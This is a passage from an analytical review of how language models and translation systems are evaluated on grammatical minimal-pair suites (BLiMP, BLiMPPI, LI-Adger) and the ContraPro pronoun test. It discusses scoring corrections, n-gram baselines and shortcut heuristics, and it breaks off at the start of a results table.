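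The heavy overlap supports their argument that the lack of a threshold does not prove that a model hasn't learned the grammar. But pairing helped real models much less than in the invented example, where it raised the figure from 70% to 100%. A model with a large penalty for errors should get nearly all well-matched pairs right, so for the remaining 20%, either the messages were not well matched or the models had not learned the contrast.

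The framework alone cannot settle which. Hu and colleagues warn that loosely controlled pairs, such as those in Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues' *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), can make models look worse than they are. The concern is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure. To test it properly, researchers would need to estimate how probable the messages are without using the scores they are trying to explain.

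Hu and colleagues also find it puzzling that models almost always write grammatical sentences when their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so poorly. A possible explanation follows from their equations, in which all the ungrammatical sentences together have a probability of about $\epsilon$. A model with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 would therefore write a grammatical sentence about 99% of the time, but an ungrammatical version of a very common message can still be more probable than a grammatical sentence about something unusual.

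Hu and colleagues respond to the charge of double standards by arguing that a fair test has to suit whoever or whatever is being tested. Language models learn to predict text, so it makes sense to test them by comparing probabilities. This justifies comparing paired sentences to measure models, but it does not show that a model has anything like a person's sense that a single sentence is wrong, which was a large part of what Leivada and colleagues were asking about.

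### Correcting for length and word frequency

Long sentences and rare words lower a sentence's probability, but they have much less effect on how acceptable people find it. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, compare it with a more flexible formula of their own, called MORCELA:

$$\text{SLOR}=\frac{p-u}{\ell}\qquad\qquad\text{MORCELA}=\frac{p-\beta u+\gamma}{\ell}$$

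In both formulas, $p$ is the log probability of the sentence and $\ell$ is its number of tokens. The term $u$ is what the log probability would be if each token's probability were its overall frequency, ignoring context. SLOR therefore measures how much, on average, context helps the model predict each token.

Suppose two five-token sentences, one with common words and one with rare ones, have log probabilities of −20 and −30 and $u$ values of −35 and −45. The first sentence is far more probable, but both have a SLOR of 3.0.

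SLOR assumes the right size of correction is the same for every model. MORCELA instead estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from human ratings, and is identical to SLOR when $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0. Tjuatja and colleagues tested both on 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, using two families of models with up to 30 billion parameters. They fitted the formula on some sentences and tested it on the rest.

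MORCELA matched human ratings better for every model. Its correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than raw log probability's. The ratings of two groups of people correlated at 0.86, and MORCELA closed at most 46% of the gap between SLOR and that level. Most of the improvement came from $\gamma$, which favours shorter sentences and so partly undoes the division by length.

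The fitted $\beta$ was below 1 for every model, so SLOR corrects too much for word frequency. The value tended to be smaller for larger models, which Tjuatja and colleagues attribute to those models being better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical, for instance, is rare in general but may be likely in a scientific article. They recommend fitting the correction separately for each model.

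If the two sentences of a pair have the same number of tokens and equally common words, $u$ and $\ell$ are the same for both, and all these formulas rank the same sentence higher as raw probability does. If the match is imperfect, the corrections can change the result. Suppose the correct verb form is 20 times as likely as the wrong one in its context, but also 30 times as common in general. The wrong form would score higher with $\beta$ at 1, but the correct form would score higher with $\beta$ at 0.7, because the correction would shrink from a factor of 30 to about 11.

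Length raises the same problem. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "sub-linear" correction, which divides a sentence's log probability by a quantity that grows more slowly than the number of tokens. The square root of the number of tokens is a simple example. Suppose a correct sentence has four tokens and a log probability of −14, and a wrong one has five tokens and a log probability of −16.5. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −3.5 and −3.3, so the wrong sentence scores higher. Dividing by the square root gives −7.0 and −7.4, so the correct sentence scores higher.

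Liu and colleagues report that their correction reduces length bias in Chinese, Japanese and English suites. Models with up to 32 billion parameters still had trouble with Chinese reflexives, quantifiers and ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in) after the correction, so length bias does not explain all of their errors. Liu and colleagues advise choosing a scoring formula to suit both the models and the particular pairs. Researchers have not settled on one formula. Popa and colleagues, for example, scored their Romanian pairs with SLOR.

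Rare words matter less for pairs than one might expect. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt each of the 67 BLiMP sets in three versions, one each with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words appear less than once in six million words of text. One of the rare-word pairs contrasts "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" with "This taxonomy alters this dealerships".

Sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer, but the accuracy of the seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare words. Rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair but mostly did not change which one the models preferred, as one would expect from Hu and colleagues' framework.

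The losses were concentrated in pairs that depend on knowing something about a particular word. To choose between "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", one has to know that "lug" can take an object and "loll" can't. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly on contrasts marked by word endings, such as agreement. Correcting for frequency would be a mistake if it hid these losses, because knowing how a verb behaves is part of knowing grammar.

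### What a matched pair does not rule out

Hu and colleagues show that a model that reflects how people write reasonably accurately should prefer the correct sentence in a well-matched pair. But a much simpler model can have the same preference. "Cats sleep" is far more common than "cats sleeps", so a model based only on counts of neighbouring word pairs could prefer "The cats sleep" to "The cats sleeps" without any representation of what a subject is.

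## How much of a grammar test can short word sequences solve?

An n-gram model is based only on counts of neighbouring words. N-gram models were the standard language models before neural networks, and researchers still train them as baselines to find out how much of a test a model can solve using only short word sequences.

An n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it. A bigram model uses one earlier word and a 5-gram model uses four. The probabilities come from counting sequences in a large body of text. For a 5-gram model, the basic formula is

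$$p(w_i\mid w_{i-4}\dots w_{i-1})=\frac{\text{count}(w_{i-4}\dots w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-4}\dots w_{i-1})}$$

If "the keys to the" occurs 1,000 times in the text and is followed by "kingdom" 50 times, the model gives "kingdom" a probability of 0.05 after those four words. Most possible five-word sequences never occur, even in billions of words, so the model falls back on a shorter sequence when it has no count for a longer one.

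A grammar test might pair "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" with the same sentence using "is". A bigram model will probably choose the wrong one, because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". A 5-gram model could do better, because the four words before the verb include "keys". But if its training text never contained "keys to the cabinet are", the model falls back on shorter sequences like "the cabinet is", which leave out the subject.

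If an n-gram model gets a pair right, a neural network's success on the same pair is only weak evidence that the network used grammar. It may have done so, but a network that had learned only word sequences would probably have succeeded too.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* cites a 2008 finding by Kam and colleagues that a bigram model, which uses only adjacent words, could pick the grammatical question from template-made pairs of questions as well as the neural models of the time. The task seems to require knowledge of sentence structure, because English speakers turn "The girl who is singing is tired" into a question by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause to the front. But a bigram model can choose correctly because "Is the girl who is singing tired?" contains the very common pair "who is", while "Is the girl who singing is tired?"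 contains the very rare "who singing".

### The 5-gram baseline on BLiMP

Warstadt and colleagues included a 5-gram model in their original BLiMP results. They trained it on 3.1 billion tokens of English text. This table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-2 and of individual people:

| Phenomenon | Example (correct / wrong) | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
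| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5% | 80.5% | 83.9% |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
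| Filler–gap dependencies | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
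| Ellipsis | … and Stacey cleans a few / a few important | 36.9% | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| All | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that local word statistics alone probably can't solve BLiMP. That is a fair conclusion about the suite as a whole, but the 5-gram model's scores vary widely across the 67 sets. It scored 100% on pairs like "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" and "Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne", but 1% on pairs like "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin".

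A set on which the 5-gram model scores near zero can be very informative, because short word sequences there almost always favor the wrong sentence. GPT-2 scored 67% on the "Monica" set, so it must have used something other than those sequences. The LSTM and another neural model, Transformer-XL, scored 2% and 1%, almost the same as the 5-gram model.

A 5-gram model can also fail for reasons unrelated to grammar. On the four sets that test agreement between neighbouring words, as in "that man" and "that men", it scored between 85% and 90%. With an adjective in between, as in "that nice man", it scored between 50% and 55%. The phrase still fits into a five-word window, but the model will have counted few of the exact combinations in the test. GPT-2 scored between 88% and 96% with the adjective present, so it can do more than recall sequences, but a simple rule would be enough for these pairs: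 after "these" or "those", prefer a noun ending in "s" within the next two words.

### Agreement with the first noun

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues examined BLiMP's six subject–verb agreement sets. In four of them, the verb comes straight after the subject, so even a bigram model could get the pairs right. The other two put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". But in all six sets the subject is the first noun in the sentence, so a model could answer every pair correctly by making the verb agree with the first noun, without identifying the subject. BLiMP's reflexive agreement sets are easier still, because only one noun comes before the reflexive pronoun.

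The two harder sets do show that a model uses more than neighbouring words. Warstadt and colleagues found that the noun in between consistently misled the 5-gram model, while all the neural models stayed above chance. But GPT-2's accuracy was 22 percentage points lower with such a noun than without one. A model that reliably followed the first-noun rule or reliably identified the subject would not lose accuracy this way. GPT-2 seems to have linked distant words in some way that a nearby noun could disrupt.

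To distinguish the two rules, a test needs sentences whose first noun is not the subject. In "Behind the doors the cat sleeps", for example, the first-noun rule gives "sleep" instead of "sleeps".

### A small neural model against word counts

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues were mainly interested in what we can learn about children from language models. Some researchers train small models on roughly as much language as a child hears, and argue that a high score on a grammar test proves that grammar can be learned from that much language. They consider successes more meaningful than failures because a low score could have many causes. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that a success proves something only if the test has no easier solution.

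Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used BabyBERTa, a neural model that other researchers had trained on about five million tokens of transcribed speech to children. Its makers also built Zorro, a test suite like BLiMP but with 23 sets and simpler words. Vázquez Martínez's team trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one that counted sequences of words and one that counted sequences of parts of speech, such as noun and verb.

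| | BabyBERTa | Word 5-gram | Part-of-speech 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.9% | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| BLiMP | 60.7% | 50.7% | 37.9% |

BabyBERTa had the best average on both Zorro and BLiMP, but at least one of the 5-gram models beat it on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets. For BLiMP, the count is 21 of 67 sets in the paper's text and 23 in its summary table. The detailed results list 65 of the sets, and a 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on 22 of those.

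On 22 of BLiMP's sets, about a third of the total, a model that only counts word sequences did better than BabyBERTa, a neural network with the same training data. On nine of those sets, the better of the 5-gram models scored below 60%, so its win mostly reflects how badly BabyBERTa did. Sets like the one that pairs "Only Bill would ever complain" with "Even Bill would ever complain" are more worrying for BLiMP. On that set, counting words gave 98.4%, while BabyBERTa scored 71.6%.

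Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also found that at least one of the two 5-gram models was right on 83.4% of Zorro and 68.3% of BLiMP, which they take as a further sign that the sets test surface properties. This is weak evidence, because if two models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

They also argue that Zorro is a weaker test than BLiMP, partly because the word 5-gram scored 78.91% on it, but according to their own tables that is BabyBERTa's score. The 5-gram scored 63.4%, close to the 61.2% that Warstadt and colleagues reported for their much better trained 5-gram on BLiMP. Zorro may still be the easier suite, since simple rules also do better on it.

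These results show how much an n-gram baseline's score depends on its training text. The 5-gram models trained on speech to children scored lower than BabyBERTa on all six subject–verb agreement sets, and reached only 33% to 56% on the four where the verb is next to the subject. The 5-gram model trained on billions of tokens scored only slightly lower than the neural models on those four. An n-gram baseline may therefore fail a test just because it was trained on too little text.

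### Rules written by hand

Since sparse counts can make a test look harder than it is, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote a simple rule for each set. The rules use only things like word order, word endings, sentence length and the presence of a particular word. These six each solve at least 99% of their BLiMP sets:

| Correct / wrong | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | Choose the shorter sentence |
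| Stacy imagines herself praising / praises this actress | Choose the longer sentence |
| Danielle finds out that / who many organizations have alarmed Chad | Choose the sentence without "wh" |
| Nina has learned who / that most men sound like | Choose the sentence with "wh" |
| Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | Choose the sentence without "ever" |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | Choose the sentence that starts with "only" |

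The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and solved 14 of its 23 sets perfectly. On BLiMP they averaged 84.4%, which is higher than GPT-2's score.

This is a serious criticism of the suites, because it shows how little the sentences within a set vary. It is much weaker evidence about what neural networks do. The people who wrote the rules could see the answers and knew which set each pair came from. A language model gets no such information, and the rules contradict one another. A model that always preferred shorter sentences would do well on the first set in the table and badly on the second. To do well on both, it would need some way of telling when to prefer the shorter sentence. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that language models work like their rules, only that this is difficult to rule out completely.

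The rules also did poorly on subject–verb agreement in BLiMP, with scores from about 50% to 74%. Making the verb agree with the first noun would have solved these sets, but that requires knowing which words are nouns and whether each is singular or plural. Even a simple linear rule can therefore depend on quite a lot of grammatical knowledge, and a model that followed this one would know a good deal about English words despite being wrong about English structure.

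### Sentences chosen by linguists

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger as an alternative to templates. It is a collection of examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. It has 519 sentence types, with eight handwritten, plausible examples of each. Native speakers rated how acceptable each sentence was, and the researchers arranged the examples into 2,391 pairs.

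All the models fell further short of people on these pairs than on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models when scored with SLOR, the correction for length and word frequency. It also came close to a version of RoBERTa, a larger neural model, trained on 10 million words. But the trigram model had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 100 million words.

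Someone who judges sentences by their structure should give similar ratings to sentences with the same structure and different words. The collection has eight examples of each type, so Vázquez Martínez and colleagues put all scores on a common scale and measured how much they varied within each type. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.451 to 0.554.

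This suggests that the neural models' scores depended more on the particular words. But the trigram model varied by only 0.331 when scored with plain log probability, making it the most human-like model on this measure. With SLOR it varied by 0.599, more than any other model. Because this measure depends so much on the scoring formula, it is a poor guide to which model has best learned grammar.

Hu and colleagues' complaint that such pairs are loosely controlled is also partly justified. "John tried himself to win" is a word longer than "John tried to win". In another pair, the sentence marked as wrong is "Sarah accurately counted the change", which most English speakers would accept. People rated it 1.21 on average, compared with 1.23 for "Sarah counted the change accurately", but a model that prefers the first sentence still loses a point. LI-Adger is much harder than BLiMP to solve with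 a simple rule, but a wrong answer on it is also harder to interpret.

### Polarity items in 33 languages

The most detailed recent evidence comes from BLiMPPI, Güven and colleagues' suite of 12,866 sentence pairs on polarity items, such as "anymore" in "She does not drink milk anymore". The researchers made most of the wrong sentences by removing or replacing the negation in real sentences.

Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model for each language, usually on the equivalent of one gigabyte of English text. Accuracy averaged 63.2% and ranged from 32.6% in Norwegian Bokmål to 92.3% in Hungarian, which has only 13 pairs. Some of this variation comes from differences between the languages. In Turkish, where the 5-gram scored 40.7%, negation is a suffix inside the verb, so a model that counts whole words treats *yapmadı* ("didn't do") and *yaptı* ("did") as two different words.

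Accuracy also varied with the type of edit. In the languages with both kinds, the 5-gram models scored 71.6% when the researchers replaced the negation with another word and 60.0% when they deleted it. Deletion makes the wrong sentence shorter, which tends to make it more probable. Some of the 5-gram models' failures may therefore be due to length rather than a lack of clues in the neighbouring words.

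The researchers then divided the pairs by whether the 5-gram model for the language got them right. Gemma is a family of multilingual models from Google. The Goldfish models are small neural networks, each trained on a single language.

| Model | 5-gram right | 5-gram wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 93.5% | 73.6% | 19.9 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 98.5% | 87.8% | 10.7 |
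| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 96.1% | 86.6% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 97.9% | 94.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 6.8 |

Every model did better on the pairs that the 5-gram model got right than on those it got wrong, and in every multilingual family this gap shrank as the models got larger. Güven and colleagues found that the 5-gram model's success predicted errors better than any other factor they examined. They argue that tests of this kind should include such baselines as standard.

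The pairs that a 5-gram model gets wrong may be harder in general, so the gap may not mean that the smaller models rely on short word sequences. The pairs it gets wrong tend, for instance, to have more words between the negation and the polarity item, and distance also lowered the accuracy of every neural model. Mislabelled pairs could also widen the gap. If the sentence labelled wrong is actually acceptable, a 5-gram model and a neural model may both assign it the higher probability, and the pair will count as an error for both.

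The scores in the third column are better evidence of an ability beyond word sequences. The larger Goldfish models were trained on the same amount of text as the 5-gram models, from the same collection, yet they chose correctly in 87.8% of the pairs that the 5-gram models got wrong. The largest Gemma model scored 96.1%, which a model limited to five-word sequences would be unlikely to match.

The division into solvable and unsolvable pairs is rough, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. Suppose the 5-gram models could solve 26.4% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. They would score $26.4+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 73.6=63.2\%$, the average that Güven and colleagues report. About 58% of the pairs counted as solvable would be lucky guesses. Those pairs would be as hard for other models as the unsolvable ones, so including them would make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it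 is.

Guessing alone can't explain this result, however. If the multilingual models scored 87.7% on the pairs that the 5-gram models got right by luck, they would need an impossible score of about 104% on the other solvable pairs to average 94.5%. The 5-gram models must have succeeded more often on pairs that were easy for other reasons. A better division would count a pair as solvable only if several 5-gram models, trained on different texts, all got it right.

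A model that succeeds on the remaining pairs could still be using other shortcuts. When the only change is a missing negation, a model can get the pair right by checking whether a negative word appears anywhere in the sentence. But the negation also has to be in the right place. "The man who does not smoke drinks milk anymore" has a negation but is still ungrammatical.

One BLiMP set comes closer to testing this. It pairs "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" with "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes". Both sentences have the same words, but "only" is nearer to "ever" in the second, which is ungrammatical. In Warstadt and colleagues' results, the 5-gram model scored 30%, GPT-2 scored 85% and people scored 72%. GPT-2 can't have succeeded by checking for "only" or by preferring it close to "ever". Choosing the sentence that begins with "only"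 would solve the whole set, but something would have to explain why GPT-2 followed that rule here.

There is direct evidence that surface rules remain a problem for small models. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews models trained on no more than 100 million words. The best scored 86% on BLiMP, close to the 88.6% scored by individual people. But GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words scored barely above chance on a newer set of pairs testing question formation, a phenomenon on which a bigram model had once done well.

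Bazin and colleagues also describe a test of whether models generalize from surface features, such as the order of "the" and "a", or from grammatical ones, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most of the models entered in a 2023 competition for small language models tended to generalize from surface features. Models trained on far more text may behave differently, but we could not tell from a high BLiMP score alone which kind of rule they had learned.

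## Do translation systems that pass a pronoun test work out what the pronoun refers to?

Experiments since 2018 have found several ways for translation systems to get many answers right on a pronoun test without finding the antecedent, the noun that the pronoun stands for. Such a test looks harder to pass with shortcuts than one of subject–verb agreement, because translating "it" into German seems to require finding the antecedent, which is often in an earlier sentence, beyond the reach of a 5-gram model.

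### Three German words for "it"

Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and a pronoun has to match the gender of its antecedent. "It" becomes *er* for a masculine noun, *sie* for a feminine one and *es* for a neuter one. Gender often has little to do with meaning. Two common words for a curtain, for example, are the masculine *der Vorhang* and the feminine *die Gardine*.

Müller and colleagues built a suite of such triples called ContraPro. In one item, the English sentence "It could get tangled in your hair" follows a sentence about a bat. The German for "bat" is *Fledermaus*, a feminine noun, so the correct translation is *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen*. The two wrong versions begin with *Er* and *Es*. All three are grammatical, so a system that ignores the earlier sentence can't rule out the wrong ones on grammar alone.

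Müller and colleagues extracted the items automatically from film and television subtitles. They used software to link each pronoun to its antecedent, and kept a sentence pair only if both the pronouns and their antecedents matched across the two languages. They then drew 4,000 items for each German pronoun, 12,000 in all. In their training data, "it" lined up with *es* about four times as often as with *sie* and nearly six times as often as with *er*, so a system that always chose *es* would often be right in ordinary text. It would score only 33.3% on ContraPro because the three pronouns are equally common there.

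The first systems tested strongly favored *es*. One that translated each sentence in isolation scored 44% overall, with 85% on *es*, 31% on *sie* and 17% on *er*. The best system that also used the previous sentence scored 60% but still got fewer than half of the *er* and *sie* items right.

Oddly, systems did better when the antecedent was further away. The sentence-level system could not see antecedents in earlier sentences, yet it scored 38% when the antecedent was one sentence back and 67% when it was more than three sentences back. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the uneven distribution of correct answers. *Es* is right in 27% of the items with an antecedent one sentence back, but in 75% of those with an antecedent more than three back.

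Systems that read one previous sentence also improved on items whose antecedent was two sentences back. One such item is "What's with the door? It won't open. Is it locked?" The system's input leaves out the sentence that mentions the door but includes the previous German sentence, which translates "it" as *sie*. Repeating that pronoun gives the right answer. People also repeat pronouns this way, since successive "it"s usually refer to the same thing, but a system can do so without working out what that thing is.

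### Three small edits

Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020), in *ContraCAT*, asked whether higher scores on ContraPro meant that systems were resolving the pronouns. They trained two translation systems on film subtitles, the same kind of text as the test, after removing the documents the test items came from. The sentence-level system scored about 46%, and the context-aware one, which also read the previous sentence in English and German, scored 75.4%.

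They then made small changes to the previous sentence and measured the context-aware system again:

| Edit | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a phrase | "The Church is merciful" becomes "It is true: the Church is merciful" | 75.4% | 63.5% |
| Add a possessor | "I hear her voice!" becomes "I hear Maria's voice!" | 72.9% | 58.3% |
| Replace the German noun with a synonym of another gender | *Der Vorhang geht hoch* becomes *Die Gardine geht hoch* | 69.8% | 64.1% |

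The starting scores differ because only 3,838 items were suitable for a possessor and only 1,531 for a synonym.

The added phrase leaves the antecedent where it was, so a system that had worked out what "it" referred to should not be affected. The score may have dropped because the system copied the wrong pronoun. "It is true" normally becomes *es ist wahr*, which puts an *es* in the previous sentence, just as the door example had a *sie*. A comparison of two wordings supports this explanation. Adding "and it is true" at the end of the sentence gave 65.1%, while "and that is true" gave 70.4%.

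Unfamiliar text probably also accounts for some of the loss. Adding an opening quotation mark after "it is true:" lowered the score by another eight points, to 55.2%, even though the mark doesn't change what "it" refers to.

How far the score dropped depended on the possessor. "My father's" lowered it by less than one point, but personal names lowered it by between 12 and 15 points, whether the name was Maria or Peter. "It" can't refer to Maria, so the name should not matter. "The company's" lowered the score to 63.0%, but that edit is a less fair test, because "it" could refer to a company.

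Unlike the other two edits, the synonym edit changes the right answer. When *Vorhang* becomes *Gardine*, the correct pronoun changes from *er* to *sie*. A system that ignored the noun would keep its old answers and get every previously correct item wrong, so it could score at most 30.2%. The context-aware system scored 64.1%, so it must often have changed its pronoun to match the new noun.

Stojanovski and colleagues checked 100 of the synonym items by hand. The system went from right to wrong on 14 of them, and four of those 14 had a questionable synonym. If that rate holds for the whole set, the system was right both before and after the edit on about 56% of the items.

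The context-aware system still scored higher under each edit than the sentence-level one, which scored 23% on the items that could take a possessor and 27% on those that could take a synonym. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the context-aware system resolves pronouns to some extent, but probably with brittle heuristics.

### Testing one step at a time

The edits revealed a weakness but not its cause, so Stojanovski and colleagues divided the task into three steps. Take "The cat and the actor were hungry. It was hungrier." A system that worked methodically would:

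1. list the things that "it" could refer to, which excludes the actor because he is human;
2. decide which of them "it" does refer to, if any;
3. find the gender of the German noun and choose the pronoun that matches, here *sie* for *die Katze*.

They wrote templates for each step and filled them with animals, foods, drinks and professions. When a template had two possible antecedents, the German nouns for them always had different genders, so the system's pronoun showed which one it had chosen.

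| Step | What the template tests | Example | Sentence-level | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluding humans | The cat and the actor were hungry. However it was hungrier. | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | Word overlap | The cat ate the apple and the dog drank the water. It ate the apple quickly. | 33% | 47% |
| 2 | World knowledge | The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry. | 32% | 56% |
| 2 | "It" that refers to nothing | The cat ate the sausage. It was raining. | 100% | 100% |
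| 2 | "It" that refers to an event | The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise. | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | Noun gender | I saw a cat. It was big. | 23% | 94% |

The context-aware system had learned the gender of German nouns. When the previous sentence contained a single noun, it chose the matching pronoun 94% of the time, but it was less accurate when there were two candidate nouns.

The system scored 47% on the word-overlap templates, slightly worse than choosing at random between the two candidates. It scored 64.1% when the repeated verb came from the first clause, as in "The cat ate and the dog drank. It ate a lot", but 39.0% when the verb came from the second clause ("It drank a lot"). A system that matched the verbs would have done equally well on both. It did not do much better on world knowledge, scoring 56%, where a random choice between the cat and the cookie would give 50%.

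The system usually defaulted to the neuter pronoun *es* when the correct translation was unclear. When Stojanovski and colleagues gave it sentences with no antecedent, such as "Wow! She unlocked it", it used *es* 91.5% of the time. With "unlocked", however, it used the feminine *sie* most often, presumably because people mostly unlock doors and *Tür* is feminine. Associations like this may also help explain how a sentence-level system can score above 33.3% on ContraPro.

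### How one habit produces both successes and failures

The preference for *es* accounts for the highest scores in the table as well as some of the lowest. The right translation of "it" in sentences like "It was raining" and "It came as a surprise" is always *es*, and the sentence-level system got all of these right without seeing the previous sentence. A score of 96% or 100% is therefore no evidence that a system can tell whether "it" refers to an event or an object.

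On the template with humans, the context-aware system chose *es* every time, so its 44% score is the share of items in which *es* was correct. In the word lists, seven of the 25 animals are neuter in German, and each can be paired with any of the 20 professions. The other 18 can each be paired with only ten professions, because the two nouns must differ in gender. *Es* is therefore correct in 140 of the 320 possible combinations, or 43.75%.

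The same pattern appears in ContraPro. The context-aware system scored 95.3% on *es*, 66.8% on *sie* and 64.0% on *er*. Suppose a system found the right gender in 65% of all items and answered *es* in the rest. It would get 65% of the *er* and *sie* items right, all of the *es* items, and 76.7% overall, which is very close to the actual 75.4%. On this rough model, nearly 12 points of the score come from correct guesses. ContraPro balances the three pronouns, so a system can't score well by always answering *es*, but defaulting to *es* still raises the score of a system that finds some of the antecedents.

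### Retraining the system without teaching it to find antecedents

Stojanovski and colleagues tried to remove the habit by adding training examples. They took subtitles in which "it" referred to something in neither the current sentence nor the previous one, such as "I told you before. It is red." They made two copies of each with the other German pronouns, so that the training data contained *Es ist rot*, *Er ist rot* and *Sie ist rot* as translations of the same English. Because the antecedent was missing, the system could learn only that all three pronouns were possible.

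After this retraining, its ContraPro score rose from 75.4% to 85.3%. Retraining on the original subtitles without the extra copies added only about two points. General translation quality, measured by BLEU, stayed about the same (31.5 before and 32.2 after).

The gains came from the two less common pronouns. Accuracy rose to 88.2% on *er* and 90.6% on *sie*, and fell to 77.2% on *es*. The system also improved on the template with humans, from 44% to 71%. But accuracy on word overlap reached only 51%, and accuracy on world knowledge did not improve. The system defaulted to *es* less often, which let it use the noun genders it had already learned, but it was hardly any better at deciding between two candidates.

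The retraining also lowered accuracy on pronouns that refer to events from 96% to 46%. The system often translated the "It" in sentences like "It came as a surprise" as *er* or *sie*, which is never correct. Stojanovski and colleagues think their software mistook some references to events for references to objects and so produced wrong training examples. ContraPro could not detect this drop because it contains only pronouns that refer to nouns.

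A rough calculation suggests that the retrained system might be worse on ordinary text. In Müller and colleagues' training data, *es* made up about 70% of the cases in which "it" was aligned with one of the three pronouns. Weighted by those frequencies, the system's accuracy would fall from about 86% to 81% after retraining, even though its ContraPro score rose by ten points. These figures are only approximate, because the frequencies include uses such as "it is raining", which ContraPro leaves out. A gentler version of the retraining raised the ContraPro score to 81.3% while accuracy on *es* stayed at 92.7%, which would give a weighted accuracy of about 88%.

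A ContraPro score appears to combine at least two things: how well a system finds antecedents, and what it does when it can't find one. Two systems that find antecedents equally well could differ by several points because they handle the remaining cases differently. Stojanovski and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their per-pronoun results strongly support it. Researchers who use ContraPro should report the three pronouns separately, which takes no extra work.

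The retrained system also remained sensitive to the synonym edit. Its score on those items fell from 93% to 67%, a much larger drop than the original system's. Perhaps it had learned to rely more on the usual German translation of the English noun. If "curtain" is usually translated as *Vorhang*, a system that relies partly on the English noun will tend to choose *er* even when the German sentence has *Gardine*. The study does not test this explanation.

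These results all come from one small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which read only one previous sentence as context. The templates are also artificial. Few subtitles describe a cat eating an apple while a dog drinks water, so some of the errors may come from the strange text rather than an inability to resolve pronouns. The context-aware system also did better than the sentence-level one on most templates that required context. The study is good evidence that this system relied heavily on shortcuts, but not that it ignored antecedents.

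### What language models do with the earlier sentences

Some small language models now score about as high on ContraPro as the retrained system. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested four small models, giving each the five previous sentences in both languages. EuroLLM scored 87.8% with nine billion parameters and 84.8% with 1.7 billion. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are similar in size to the smaller EuroLLM, scored 73.4% and 69.9%.

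Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, reported only 51.4% for an earlier version of the nine-billion-parameter EuroLLM. They left out items whose antecedent was in the same sentence, but that can't explain much of the gap between this score and the newer model's. Even if the newer model got all 2,400 of those items right, it would need about 85% on the others to reach its overall score. The rest of the gap must come from the model version, the prompt or other details of the set-up.

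Mohammed and Niculae also tested whether models used the earlier sentences at all. In one test they replaced each antecedent with a random word of a different gender, and in another they replaced all the earlier sentences with random tokens. They kept the original pronoun as the "correct" answer in both tests.

| Model | Correct context | Antecedent replaced | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
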